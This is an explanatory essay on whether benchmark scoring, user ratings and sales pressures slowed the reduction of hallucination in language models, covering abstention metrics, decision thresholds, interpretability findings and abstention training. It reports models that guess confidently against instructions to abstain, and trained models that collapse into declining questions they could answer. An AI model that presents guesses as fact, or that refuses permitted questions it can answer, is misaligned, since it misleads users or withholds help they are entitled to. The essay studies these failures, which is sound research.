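# Did the Cost of Saying "I Don't Know" Slow the Reduction of AI Hallucination?

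## The claim and the measures needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and some of their answers to factual questions are false. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, attributes part of the problem to how tests score a missing answer. In its example, a test asks for someone's date of birth, which the model does not have. A guess of September 10 has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. Over a thousand such questions, a model that guessed would give about three correct answers and 997 false ones, yet it would rank above a model that always answered "I don't know" and gave no false dates.

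*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the post, describes a trial of this kind. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. The claim at issue is therefore that these rates fell more slowly than they could have, partly because a model that often declines to answer looks worse, pleases people less and is harder to sell.

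### How training produces false answers

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a vast amount of text through the model and adjust it until it predicts the next word well. Nobody labels the statements in that text as true or false, so this stage favours likely text whether or not it is true. Errors in spelling and matching brackets disappear as models grow because both follow consistent patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. OpenAI compares the task to sorting photographs of pets by the pet's birthday, at which any algorithm would fail. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on such errors. In a simplified setting where every fact is arbitrary, a freshly pretrained model should go wrong on at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should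 hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. The bound assumes a weak form of calibration, which pretraining tends to produce. A calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A finished product could still avoid hallucinating by answering only a fixed set of questions and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

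Post-training is the second stage, which shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. Developers typically give the model examples of good replies and then reward it for producing more of them. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the assistant is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Kalai and colleagues count RLHF among the techniques that have reduced hallucination, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Post-training is also the natural stage for teaching a model to decline, for instance by rewarding "I don't know" on questions that it usually gets wrong. But it will favor guessing if raters prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance, or if a developer chooses between versions of a model using tests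 that give no credit for declining.

### Hallucination, abstention, refusal and hedging

Hallucination here means a false statement that a model presents as fact, mainly a wrong answer to a factual question. Researchers also use the word when a model contradicts the material it was given. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in ten separate trials. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) follows an earlier survey in separating such errors of faithfulness, which concern the supplied text or instructions, from errors of factuality, which conflict with knowledge about the world. The claim is about factuality. The same paper adds that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing, since models also reproduce common human misconceptions. A model that declines whenever its confidence is low will therefore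 still repeat a popular myth with high confidence.

Abstention means declining to answer a question because the model lacks the answer or has low confidence in it. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered with a statistical term, Claude with an investment fund and DeepSeek with "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong; one correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. A chatbot would have abstained if it had replied "I don't know" or asked where the user had come across the letters. Over-abstention means abstaining on a question the model would have answered correctly.

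A safety refusal can look much the same as an abstention, but the model declines because an answer would be harmful or offensive, whether or not it would be correct. For example, a model should refuse a request for the synthesis of a nerve agent even if it could describe every step correctly. Over-refusal is the corresponding mistake, in which a model refuses a harmless request on safety grounds, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a stalled process. To train safety refusals, a developer has to recognise certain kinds of request, which the wording often reveals, whereas training abstention requires an estimate of whether the model's own answer would be right. That can differ between two questions with nearly identical wording.

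A hedged answer supplies the information and marks it as doubtful, for example "I would guess 1974, but I am not certain". In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose to count only confident errors as hallucinations, meaning errors delivered without an appropriate qualification. On their definition, a wrong date with an honest warning is a hypothesis for the user to check. They also require the hedge to reflect the model's uncertainty about that particular answer, because users can't tell which answers to doubt if a model hedges all of them. Hedging is thus an alternative to both guessing and silence, which weakens any argument that assumes developers had to choose between those two. Hedged answers are also hard to score. Kalai and colleagues admit that their own division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy"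 with no place for degrees of uncertainty.

### Three outcomes and four measures

With that simplification, a model asked a factual question gives the right answer, gives a wrong one, or abstains. The number of right answers is *c*, the number of wrong answers is *w*, the number of abstentions is *a*, and the total is *N*.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, so an abstention lowers it as much as an error does. The answer rate is the share of questions that the model attempts. Attempted accuracy is the share of those attempts that are correct. The Omniscience hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

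A hypothetical example shows how far these measures can diverge. A developer asks one model the same 100 questions under two settings, an eager one in which it nearly always answers and a cautious one in which it abstains more often.

| Measure | Formula | Eager setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | *c* / *w* / *a* | 80 / 18 / 2 | 74 / 5 / 21 |
| Accuracy | *c* ÷ *N* | 80% | 74% |
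| Answer rate | (*c* + *w*) ÷ *N* | 98% | 79% |
| Attempted accuracy | *c* ÷ (*c* + *w*) | 82% | 94% |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | *w* ÷ (*w* + *a*) | 90% | 19% |

In the eager setting, the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but has an Omniscience hallucination rate of 90%. The rate covers only the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 18 of those instead of abstaining. A model with 99 right answers, one wrong answer and no abstentions would have a rate of 100%. The cautious setting removes 13 errors but also withholds six answers that would have been right, so accuracy (the answer rate multiplied by attempted accuracy) drops by six points. A developer who looks at accuracy alone will therefore favour the eager setting.

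The last measure takes its name from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The models get no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong, so a high rate shows that a model is guessing against instructions. A separate model grades the replies, with a fourth category for answers that are accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. These count as not correct, and the full formula includes them in the denominator. The grader marks a reply as "not attempted" only when it contains no answer, so a wrong answer with a hedge can still count as wrong.

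Published figures show the same pattern as the invented ones. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports an accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5, the highest of any model in April 2026, and an Omniscience hallucination rate of 86%. The model failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, and 86% of 43 is about 37, so it gave about 37 wrong answers for every 57 right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones. GPT-5.5 was therefore more reliable on the questions it attempted, although anyone who read the hallucination rate as the share of answers that are false would conclude the opposite.

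Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) describes the rate as the tendency to guess when a model does not know the answer, and puts it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came second among all models in accuracy that November. This is reasonable shorthand, but the test records only that an answer was wrong, so a confident misconception counts the same as a blind guess. Marking errors are also possible. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that exact matching will fail a valid answer if the list of accepted answers omits it. Dates also matter when comparing figures, because the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original.

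AA-Omniscience also has a headline score that adds a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one and gives zero for abstaining. Every scoring scheme like this has a break-even confidence, the probability of being right above which answering scores better on average than abstaining. In the birthday example, the break-even confidence is zero, so any guess is worth making.

### The claim in six premises

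The claim can now be set out in steps.

1. Models could have abstained selectively, declining mainly the questions that they would have got wrong.
2. Abstaining lowered scores on benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models.
3. Abstaining displeased users, whose ratings feed training.
4. Abstaining threatened sales.
5. Refusing toxic requests carried no comparable cost.
6. Developers set answer rates in response to these costs.

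The conclusion is that hallucination fell more slowly than it could have.

Researchers have argued for different parts of this claim. Kalai and colleagues focus on benchmarks and find that most give no credit for abstaining. They write that reducing hallucination often lowers accuracy, which "impedes adoption". Yona and colleagues make a claim close to the premise about answer rates. They say that developers are often unwilling to accept a "utility tax", their term for the correct answers that a cautious model withholds.

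The conclusion requires selective abstention. If a model cannot distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, a developer gains little by making it decline more often, whatever customers prefer. Benchmarks, user ratings and sales are separate sources of pressure, and any one of them might have been enough to discourage abstention. But a customer may choose a model by its benchmark scores, so the effects of these pressures cannot simply be added together. The premise about answer rates has to connect the pressures to what developers did. A low answer rate in a rival's product, or a high one in a developer's own, does not show why anyone chose that rate.

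Toxic requests are relevant because developers already train their models to refuse many of them, which invites the objection that developers can hardly be averse to declining as such. The premise is that a safety refusal had little downside, while an abstention had a larger one. If this is false, the downside of abstention could still have been large enough to slow progress, but the contrast between refusal and abstention would need another explanation. Models can do either too often, and testers now check for both. A Safety Index that Artificial Analysis published on December 1, 2026 measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones.

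How much the claim explains depends on how many errors a developer could have avoided by accepting more abstentions. In the invented case, the cautious setting removes 13 of the 18 wrong answers. If the developer shipped the eager setting for its accuracy score, the accuracy lost by abstaining explains those 13. The other five occur in both settings and need a different explanation, such as missing knowledge or a misconception in the training text. Researchers have no such table for real models, so they must estimate the two portions from indirect evidence.

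The main rival explanation is that developers would have accepted more abstention if they could have limited it to questions a model would get wrong, but they couldn't tell which questions those were. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may be unable to separate their true answers from their errors, in which case a model could eliminate its errors only by also withholding a lot of correct information.

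## When a wrong answer costs less than no answer

Whether a model should attempt a question depends on its chance of being right and on what a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer are each worth. Call these three values R, W and N (so N no longer stands for the number of questions). If the model is right with probability p, an attempt is worth pR + (1 − p)W on average, and abstaining is worth N. Answering therefore pays when

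pR + (1 − p)W > N, or equivalently

p > (N − W) / (R − W).

The fraction on the right is the break-even confidence, p*. It is the value of no answer on a scale where a wrong answer is 0 and a right answer is 1. Doubling all three values, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change p*.

Plain accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so p* = (0 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0, as in the birthday example. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the best policy under such scoring is never to abstain. The headline score of AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for a wrong answer, so p* = (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5. A penalty of three points would raise p* to (0 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 0.75.

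The break-even confidence drops below zero when giving no answer is worth less than giving a wrong one. For example, a customer might value a right answer at 1, a wrong answer at 0 and no answer at −0.25, which gives p* = −0.25. Every probability is higher than that, so the best policy is to answer every question, even those the model is sure to get wrong.

### Chow's reject option

Engineers worked on this problem decades before chatbots. C. K. Chow, of the Burroughs Corporation, published the rule in 1957 for machines that read numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on business documents. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints that paper together with Chow's 1970 sequel. Faced with a smudged character, such a machine could read it correctly, misread it or reject it, and Chow assigned a cost to each outcome. The machine estimates the probability of every possible character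 and rejects the smudge if the highest probability is below

(cost of misreading − cost of rejecting) / (cost of misreading − cost of correct reading).

A cost is a value with its sign reversed, so this is the same fraction as p*. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restates the rule as a threshold that depends on the relative costs of error and rejection.

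Chow required a misreading to cost more than a rejection and expected it usually to cost much more, since undetected errors were the most serious concern in designing these machines. An operator could also scan a rejected document again or inspect it by hand. When a chatbot declines to answer, no operator takes over, and the user must look elsewhere. The claim about hallucination depends on the assumption that, for the companies that built chatbots, this difference narrowed the gap between the two costs or even made a wrong answer cost less than no answer.

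### A thousand questions

To see how the choice of values matters, suppose a perfectly calibrated model gets 1,000 questions. It is 95% confident in its answers to 400 of them, 60% confident on 300, and 15% confident on the other 300. The developer can let it answer every question, have it decline the 15% group, or have it decline both the 15% and 60% groups.

| Measure | Answer everything | Decline the 15% band | Decline the 15% and 60% bands |
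|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 605 / 395 / 0 | 560 / 140 / 300 | 380 / 20 / 600 |
| Accuracy | 60.5% | 56% | 38% |
| Answer rate | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Attempted accuracy | 60.5% | 80% | 95% |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | 100% | 32% | 3% |
| Score at +1 / 0 / 0 (right / wrong / none) | 605 | 560 | 380 |
| Score at +1 / −1 / 0 | 210 | 420 | 360 |
| Score at +1 / −3 / 0 | −580 | 140 | 320 |

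Each scoring rule favours a different policy, although the model's knowledge is the same in all three columns. Declining the 15% band removes 255 errors and loses only 45 right answers. Declining the 60% band removes another 120 errors but loses 180 right answers, which is worthwhile only if the break-even confidence is above 60%. The last 20 errors are scattered among the 400 questions on which the model is most confident, so the developer can remove them only by giving up 380 right answers.

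Suppose users value a right answer at +1, a wrong answer at −1 and no answer at 0, but the developer picks the version with the highest accuracy. The choice of measure then accounts for 255 of the 395 wrong answers, or about 65%. That share depends on the invented confidence bands. If the model had been at least 60% confident on every question, the same choice would have accounted for no errors.

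Real models with the same accuracy can also hallucinate at very different rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about entities such as people and places, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities acceptably. But Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama abstained far more often.

### Declining without a confidence signal

Now suppose the model still gets 605 of the 1,000 questions right but can't tell the bands apart. If it declines 300 questions at random, it loses about 182 right answers to avoid about 118 wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 42%, while attempted accuracy stays at 60.5%, so a user who receives an answer has no more reason to trust it than before. The Omniscience hallucination rate still falls from 100% to 48%. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same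 objection to counting wrong answers as a share of all questions, because withholding answers at random improves that figure without improving any decision.

Without a confidence signal, partial abstention is never the best policy. Every question appears to have the same 60.5% chance of being answered correctly, so the model should answer everything if the break-even confidence is lower than that and nothing if it is higher. With +1 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, for example, answering everything scores −580, declining 300 questions at random scores about −406 and declining everything scores zero. Nobody would sell a chatbot that answers nothing, so a developer whose model had no usable confidence signal would ship one that always answered, as would a developer who cared only about accuracy. A high answer rate alone therefore can't show whether the model lacked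 a usable signal or the developer cared only about accuracy.

To separate them, a tester has to find out what the model would have answered instead of "I don't know". Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *I-CALM* by letting a model abstain and then asking for its best guess anyway. Their score is the share of potential errors the model withheld plus the share of potential right answers it gave, minus one. Random declining scores zero and perfect selection scores one. In the example, declining the 15% band withholds 65% of the errors and keeps 93% of the right answers, for a score of about 0.57.

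### The risk–coverage curve

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the same choice for programs that classify items and may decline some. Coverage is the share of items the program classifies, which corresponds to the answer rate. Risk is the error rate among those items, or 100% minus attempted accuracy. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage, and each confidence threshold gives one point on it. The three policies in the table are points on one curve: 39.5% risk at full coverage, 20% at 70% coverage and 5% at 40% coverage. For the model without a signal, the curve is flat at 39.5% risk.

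A program can avoid all errors by declining to classify anything, so El-Yaniv and Wiener ask how many items it could classify while guaranteeing no errors. They assume that some rule classifies every item correctly. If the program has a finite list of candidate rules that includes this one, it can classify an item only when all the rules that fit its training examples agree. The share of items it classifies then approaches 100% as the examples accumulate. But with infinitely many candidates, even if they are simple rules that divide the items with a straight boundary, a program that must never err has to decline every item in some cases. A complete absence of hallucination is therefore a poor standard for judging what developers could have achieved by abstention.

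Even without a guarantee, removing the last errors means rejecting many correct answers. Chow's 1970 paper proves that, under the optimal rule, each additional rejection removes 1 − p* errors on average, where p* is the break-even confidence. At a p* of 50%, two more rejections remove one error and lose one correct answer. At 95%, removing one error takes twenty rejections and loses nineteen correct answers. Hellman and Raviv's analysis also gives an upper limit on abstentions. A calibrated model that abstains below 50% confidence declines only questions it is at least as likely to get wrong as right, so its abstentions can't exceed twice the errors it would make by answering everything.

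A developer can reduce errors by having a model answer fewer questions, which moves it along the curve, or by improving the curve itself. Yona and colleagues complain that reported reductions in hallucination often come from moving along the curve, for instance by requiring more confidence before the model answers. They want researchers to show that a new method gives more useful answers at the same error rate. Zhang and colleagues instead hold the answer rate fixed. They compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second model might do as well as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Once the answer rates match, any remaining difference in errors must come from better answers or a better choice of which answers to withhold. The claim is about developers' reluctance to have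 models answer less, so a model that hallucinates less because it knows more is not evidence of that reluctance or against it.

A developer can easily move along the curve if a separate program estimates confidence and withholds answers below a threshold, because the threshold can be changed at any time. It is harder when the model has learned in training whether to answer. Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a training method that gives a model +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained versions with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining, so that answering would score better on average only above 25%, 50% and 75% confidence, respectively. A higher reward should have lowered the answer rate, but in eight of nine combinations of model and test, the rate varied by less than five percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered between 72.7% and 73.9% of the questions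 on TriviaQA, a trivia test.

Stating the values in the prompt can be just as ineffective. Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini that it would gain 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and gain 0.4 for abstaining, which made the break-even confidence 70%. Raising the penalty to 100 increased the break-even confidence to 99%, but the share of the model's answers that were wrong hardly changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. The model responded much more to the reward for abstaining. A developer who wants a more cautious model might therefore fail to get one by these methods.

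### The two parts of the usefulness cost

When a model abstains, its users lose some answers that would have been right. They may also dislike being refused, whatever the model would have said. Suppose that a right answer is worth +1, a wrong one −1 and silence 0, and that each refusal causes an additional annoyance of d. Declining a group of questions then changes the total value by

errors avoided − right answers lost − d × refusals.

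For the 15% band, this comes to 255 − 45 − 300d. Declining is worthwhile unless the annoyance, d, exceeds 70% of the harm done by a wrong answer. For 300 questions chosen at random, the sum is about 118 − 182 − 300d, which is negative even if refusals annoy nobody.

A better confidence signal reduces the loss of right answers but not the number of refusals. A model with a perfect signal would decline exactly the 395 questions it was going to get wrong, so it would lose no right answers. Users would still get 395 refusals, 95 more than when the model declined the 15% band. If developers had good signals and still set their models to answer nearly everything, dislike of refusals or pressure to score well on benchmarks would explain that choice better than the loss of right answers.

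A model that knows more refuses less often, and users may mind a refusal less if it is helpful. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model tells the user where to find reliable information. Hedging a guess changes a different term of the formula, the harm of a wrong answer. If a warning reduces that harm from 3 points to 1, and a right answer keeps its full value, the break-even confidence drops from 75% to 50% and the model can reasonably offer more guesses.

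Training a model to refuse some questions may also reduce its right answers to questions the developer didn't target. Yona and colleagues warn that training a model to refuse obscure questions often makes it evasive about well-known facts, or less helpful with reasoning, coding and creative work. A test of only obscure questions would not detect these effects.

### Who bears each cost

In practice, the values vary with the question and the person affected, although the discussion so far has used those of a single judge. Zong and colleagues give the example of someone injured in an accident who asks a friend about the legal deadline for filing a claim. A friend who knows the courts only from television should admit to not knowing. One who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer. A mistaken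 deadline could make the claimant lose the whole case, whereas a wrong answer to a trivia question does almost no harm.

A developer can weigh wrong answers and refusals differently from a user because users notice a refusal immediately but may discover a false answer weeks later or never. Until then, they are as pleased with it as with a true one. Ratings given straight after the reply will therefore reflect annoyance at refusals but not errors that users haven't noticed.

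Suppose that a right answer is worth +1 to a user, a wrong answer −3 and no answer 0, so the user wants the model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident. The developer gains 1 point from every answer that the user believes and loses 3 from every error that the user detects. If users detect half of all errors, a wrong answer is worth −1 to the developer on average, and the break-even confidence falls to 50%. If they detect a quarter, it falls to zero. If they detect a tenth, a wrong answer is worth +0.6 to the developer, more than no answer, and the best commercial policy is never to abstain. This can happen even if users don't dislike refusals, as long as they can't check what they are told.

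*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) makes the opposite assumption in an economic model of services that sell AI answers. Users pay in each period and differ in how much they mind hallucinations. The seller chooses how much effort it puts into verification, and users cannot observe that effort. But they always notice a hallucination, and then leave the market for good. Each hallucination therefore costs the seller all of that user's future payments, which gives it a reason to verify. The incentive would be weaker if users missed some hallucinations or stayed despite them.

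Third parties have even less influence. If an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant and it invents a criminal conviction, the applicant may be turned down, perhaps without learning why. An applicant who gains nothing from a correct answer has R = N = 0, so the break-even confidence is 100% if a wrong answer does any harm. The applicant would therefore want the chatbot to answer only when certain, but neither the employer's subscription nor the employer's rating of the reply reflects that preference.

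Legal liability could make the developer pay for some of this harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the principle from the economics of accident law that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply, and that a party facing no liability will invest too little in prevention. Contracts now divide losses between the company that provides a model and the business that deploys it, but leave out the person harmed, and product-liability rules are hard to apply to the provider.

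## Whether models could tell which questions to decline

By 2022 there was good evidence that language models could roughly tell which of their answers were right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes tests in which a model answered the same question several times, then saw some of those answers and estimated the probability that a particular one was correct. On every task in which the model wrote its own answers, accuracy rose when the researchers kept only the questions whose answers it rated above 50%. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. These predictions carried over partly to unfamiliar kinds of question, and they adjusted when the researchers supplied a relevant document or a hint. However, although larger models were well calibrated on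 multiple-choice questions, replacing one option with "none of the above" made them less accurate and less well calibrated.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, showed that before post-training, the model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often it was right. After post-training, the match was clearly worse. This gives the rival explanation some support, because post-training made the model's confidence less useful for deciding which questions to decline.

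But a badly calibrated model can still abstain well. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to one group of answers, 80% of which are right, and 75% confidence to another group, 30% of which are right. Both confidence figures are too high, but a developer who withholds every answer below 85% removes the worse group. Abstaining well depends on ranking right answers above wrong ones, and the developer can correct the confidence figures afterwards.

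### What happens inside the model

In March 2025 Anthropic described part of the mechanism by which one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, declines questions. When someone asks the model about a person, a pattern of internal activity that leads to "I can't answer" is on by default. A familiar name sets off other patterns that switch the default off, and the model answers. The model said that Michael Jordan played basketball, but declined a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person. The model can hallucinate when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model never learned the fact requested. On this account, the risk is greatest for obscure questions about well-known people and things.

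Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They studied ten open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, using a mix of answerable questions and questions with no answer, such as one about a passage that lacks the relevant fact. Just before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The researchers calculated a margin by subtracting the highest score among words that begin an abstention from the highest score among words that begin an answer. The sign of this margin, positive for an answer and negative for an abstention, matched what the models wrote in 97.6% of cases.

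The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When one of each was picked at random, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure ranged from 64% to 91% across models and tests. However, the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The researchers looked for the components responsible by attaching a dial to each one that could reduce its output to zero. An algorithm set all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. The researchers ran it twice more, once with added pressure to open every dial and once with added pressure to close every dial. They counted a component as part of the decision if its dial held its position against the pressure. By this test, a median of 5.2% of a model's components took part. The components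 that favour answering tend to be in the network's earlier layers. Those that favour abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse a decision that has already built up.

Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold reduced the rate at which models answered unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%. It also raised the rate at which they declined answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%, so the models had moved along the risk–coverage curve without improving it. A small classifier that read the outputs of the same components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models, and declined only 12.7% of answerable questions, which did improve the curve. The networks therefore contained more information about answerability than the models used in deciding whether to answer.

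*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering. Their internal activity distinguishes solvable from unsolvable problems, but they often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Both findings count against the idea that models simply lacked the information they needed to abstain. However, both concern unanswerable questions, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable ones. A model that can detect that a passage gives no date may still be unable to detect that it has recalled a date incorrectly.

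### Training a model to abstain

In R-Tuning, a method from 2024, a developer puts training questions to the model, replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" wherever the model fails, and trains the model on the result. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried a version that counted a question as unknown only if all of 256 sampled answers were wrong. On four tests of factual knowledge, this reduced Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 61.4% of all questions to 11.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%. On a set of school mathematics problems, a subject outside the training, a model that had solved 83.0% of them before R-Tuning declined 91.3% of them afterwards.

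The labels also describe what the model knew when they were made, and further training changes what it knows. Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels. The model attempts each training question several times, a grader scores every attempt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In its standard form, TruthRL gives 0 for abstaining, midway between its rewards for right and wrong answers. Wei and colleagues compared this with a two-value reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Under the two-value reward, which scores abstentions the same as errors, abstentions soon fell to almost nothing.

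Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (*Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, 2026) also gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The table shows the main results of both trials as percentages of all questions. The first four rows are averages across four factual tests, which the models took without access to documents.

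| Model | Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual tests | −1 (same as an error) | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual tests | 0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual tests | −1 (same as an error) | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual tests | 0 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B, medical exam | untrained, no option to abstain | 67.5 | 32.5 | – |
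| Qwen-3-4B, medical exam | 0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B, medical exam | +0.3 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |
| Granite-3.3-2B, medical exam | untrained, no option to abstain | 46.8 | 53.2 | – |
| Granite-3.3-2B, medical exam | −0.25 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 |
| Granite-3.3-2B, medical exam | 0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| Granite-3.3-2B, medical exam | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The results for Llama-3.1-8B are the most favourable to the claim. Changing the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 42.8 points and right answers by 5.7 points. TruthRL was also selective on the hardest questions. Wei and colleagues picked out questions that almost no method could answer, even with documents to consult. TruthRL declined 84.5% of these and answered the rest wrongly, while models trained only for accuracy got nearly all of the same questions wrong.

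The tradeoff from abstaining was worse on the medical exam. At a reward of +0.3, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell by 22.2 points, but its right answers also fell by 19.5. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so declining a multiple-choice question is more likely to lose a right answer than declining an open one. Jha and colleagues used only about 100 test questions, so their percentages are rough, but Granite's collapse was too large to be due to chance.

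Granite's collapse follows from the scoring. With a reward of +0.3 for abstaining, answering scores better on average only when the model's chance of being right is above (0.3 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 65%. The untrained model was right less than half the time, so answering everything would score slightly below zero per question, while declining everything scores 0.3. Training could therefore raise the score substantially by making the model decline every question, without teaching it to tell one question from another.

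Jha and colleagues saw the opposite failure on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of them. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model sometimes produces, and after training at a reward of −0.25 the model never abstained. The researchers then prepared the model with examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning at a reward of −0.5, this model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and declined 39%. Choosing the "I don't know" examples from questions the model had got wrong, as R-Tuning does, gave a worse result, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues suspect that R-Tuning had pushed the model so far towards abstaining that reinforcement learning couldn't reverse it.

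### Why the training overshoots

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can make a model decline questions it can still answer. If most of the training questions are so hard that answering every question would lose points overall, the quickest way to raise the score is to decline more often in general. The same internal settings influence the decision on every question, so learning to decline hard questions also makes the model more likely to decline easy ones.

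Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which ought to limit the damage. To see why it may not, let *q* be the probability that the model answers a question. In the simplest case, the pressure on the model to answer more often is

*q*(1 − *q*) × (average score from answering − penalty strength × distance from the starting model).

Distance here means the change in the log-odds of answering. If the model now answers less than it used to, the distance is negative and the second term pushes the model back towards answering. But the factor *q*(1 − *q*) multiplies both terms, and it falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets almost no signal from questions it would get right, and almost no pull back towards its starting point. Meanwhile,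 its average training score rises towards zero, so the developer's chart shows steady improvement.

Che and colleagues reproduced this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 500 questions that the model could answer reliably. Its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers had chosen a mix of questions on which answering everything loses points, so the experiment doesn't indicate how often commercial training would collapse. They suggest that TruthRL may have avoided this collapse because its training questions were easier on average. Llama-3.1-8B, when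 given documents to consult, started out with slightly more right answers than wrong ones on the test that Wei and colleagues used for training.

Raising the penalty for errors may not make a model more selective either. Many developers rescale the scores within each group of attempts at a question. If a group contains one wrong answer and the rest are abstentions, that answer gets the same rescaled score whether the penalty was 1 or 4.5. With a penalty of 4.5, a model should answer only when it is more than 82% confident, but a model that rarely answers will learn a threshold of 50% instead. It will then start answering questions on which it is only 60% confident, for example, which the larger penalty was meant to prevent.

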